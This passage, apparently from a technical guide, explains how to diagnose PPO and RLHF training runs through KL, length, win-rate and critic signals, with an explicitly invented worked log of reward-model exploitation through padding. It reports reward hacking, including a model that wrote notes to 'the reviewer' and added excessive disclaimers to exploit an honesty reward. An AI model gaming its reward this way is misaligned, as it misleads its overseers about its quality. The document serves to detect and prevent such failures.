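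In the best runs by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, responses improved with the KL close to zero. Both patterns can be healthy because the tasks, starting points and penalties differed. A base model has to learn to answer questions at all, which requires moving further from the reference model than refining a chat model does.

The OLMo run is easier to trust because a program checked its answers. If the checks were sound, the rising reward meant that the model was giving more correct answers on the training tasks. With a learned reward model, the same two curves could reflect either steady improvement or steady exploitation of the reward model.

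### Fluent text with a reversed objective

The sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' project, which trained a model to write the most offensive continuations it could, is a case where KL and fluency gave no warning. The intended reward was the usual penalized one,

r − β × log-ratio.

If a bug reverses the sign of the whole expression, the reward becomes

−r + β × log-ratio.

The policy then earns more for moving away from the reference model, so its text should soon become incoherent, and both the KL curve and a glance at the samples would reveal the error. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty and left

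−r − β × log-ratio.

Training now pushed the policy toward the lowest scores while keeping its text close to natural language. In a run like this, the total reward that PPO maximizes can rise as usual, but a separate curve of the reward model's raw score, recorded before any change of sign or scale, would fall from the start.

Human comparisons would also reveal the error. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labelers two responses from the initial model and two from the current policy, and tracked how often labelers chose one of the policy's. A policy with a reversed objective would soon lose almost every comparison. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler stop a run. A program could also stop the run whenever the policy's win rate falls below a set level.

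### Early warning signs

Response length is a popular early signal. An early rise indicates what kind of response the reward model scores highly and is a reason to evaluate sooner, but it does not predict whether the run will collapse. Von Csefalvay writes that changes in length often precede more obvious failures by hundreds of steps. However, Zheng and colleagues found that length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in training under all the methods they compared, including those that remained stable.

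If the average response length stays the same but the variation disappears, the policy may be using one template for every prompt. Comparing the average length of all responses with the average for those that ended naturally shows whether the length limit is cutting many of them off.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book based on training runs with checkable rewards on one or a few GPUs, organizes its advice by symptom. When reward rises and evaluation results fall, Verma's first step is to plot each component of the reward separately and audit the model's behavior. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma checks entropy, the spread of rewards and response length together. In one run, reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so runs with checkable rewards still need a separate evaluation.

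The evaluation also has to be large enough. Verma describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. If the results are independent and yes-or-no, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more specific signal for models that handle images and text. It takes the samples on which the RL model earned a higher proxy reward than the supervised model and uses an independent judge to measure what share are exploits. This share was higher than the share among all samples across several reward designs and model sizes. For example, if 10% of all responses are exploits but 30% of those that gained reward are, exploitation is contributing disproportionately to the reward gains. The same calculation would work in RLHF for text,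 but it needs a judge that does not share the reward model's errors.

### Signs in the text, and rolling back

Some warning signs appear in a model's responses before anyone has a training curve that tracks them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

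Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behavior and changed the training environments to prevent it from returning. Changing the rewards alone would leave the learned behavior in place, and the earlier policy would face the same incentive if the environments stayed the same. The company does not name the training algorithm or describe any curves, so the case supports reading samples during a run more than it supports monitoring any particular PPO signal.

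Once someone has noticed a habit, a program can count how often it occurs. For example, plotting the share of responses that address a reviewer would show when that habit began and which tasks rewarded it, and would help developers choose which checkpoint to restore. For PPO, that checkpoint should include the critic and the optimizer's accumulated averages as well as the policy. A critic from the end of the discarded period would still predict the discarded policy's rewards.

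Automated monitoring also depends on people acting on its warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

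### A worked diagnosis

The following log is invented for illustration. A developer trains a chat model with PPO against a fixed reward model. At each checkpoint, 400 human comparisons measure how often the policy's responses beat the initial model's.

| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Win rate predicted from the reward | 50% | 65% | 73% | 82% | 89% |
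| Measured win rate | 50% | 58% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| KL to the reference (nats per response) | 0 | 6 | 11 | 24 | 48 |
| KL to the sampler (nats per token) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Average length (tokens) | 200 | 215 | 225 | 290 | 380 |
| Perplexity under the policy | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Perplexity under the reference model | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Clipped fraction | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
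| Variation explained by the critic | 55% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the measured win rate peaks near step 200. At step 300, the win rate is 6 points below its peak. This drop is less than twice its standard error of about 3.5 points, so it could be noise. But response length and KL divergence from the reference model have already begun to rise faster by then, which is a good reason to collect more comparisons at that point. By step 400, the win rate is 14 points below its peak, or four standard errors.

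Stale samples, oversized updates and critic lag are unlikely causes, because the KL to the sampler, the clipped fraction and the critic's accuracy are all steady. Truncation affects only 3% of responses, too few to explain a 14-point drop.

From step 200 to step 400, the KL per response grows by a factor of 4.4. Responses become 1.7 times as long and the KL per token grows by a factor of 2.6, so the policy's token choices have changed as well as its response length. The responses have also become more predictable to the reference model, which suggests stock phrases and repetition rather than gibberish.

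Four explanations remain, each with its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model overrates padding | Add sentences that repeat the answer to step-200 responses and score them again | The scores rise | Retrain the reward model on padded and concise answers |
| The policy exploits something other than length | Compare step-200 and step-400 responses of similar length | The step-400 responses still lose | Read the highest-scoring responses and collect labels on them |
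| The policy has lost a skill | Run the same benchmarks on both checkpoints | Scores fall on particular tasks | Add those tasks or pretraining text to the training mix |
| The evaluators use different standards from the original labelers | Have the evaluators relabel some of the reward model's training pairs | They often disagree with the original labels | Agree on instructions and relabel the data |

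If padding raises the average score by 0.5, step-400 responses do as well as step-200 responses of similar length, and the benchmarks and labels show no problem, then padding is the likely cause. The developer should restore the step-200 policy, critic and optimizer, retrain the reward model and repeat the padding test before continuing. The new reward model will give different scores, so the critic needs some training on responses from the frozen policy before PPO resumes.

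Lowering the learning rate would slow the decline but wouldn't remove the incentive to pad. Raising β would limit how far padding can spread, but would also limit useful changes.

If the KL to the sampler had instead risen tenfold at step 300, the first test would be to compare the probabilities from the training and generation programs on a new batch, before any gradient step. A large gap before training on the batch indicates a software mismatch or outdated weights in the sampler. If the gap appears only after several minibatches, the updates are too large, and fewer passes over each batch or a lower learning rate would reduce them.
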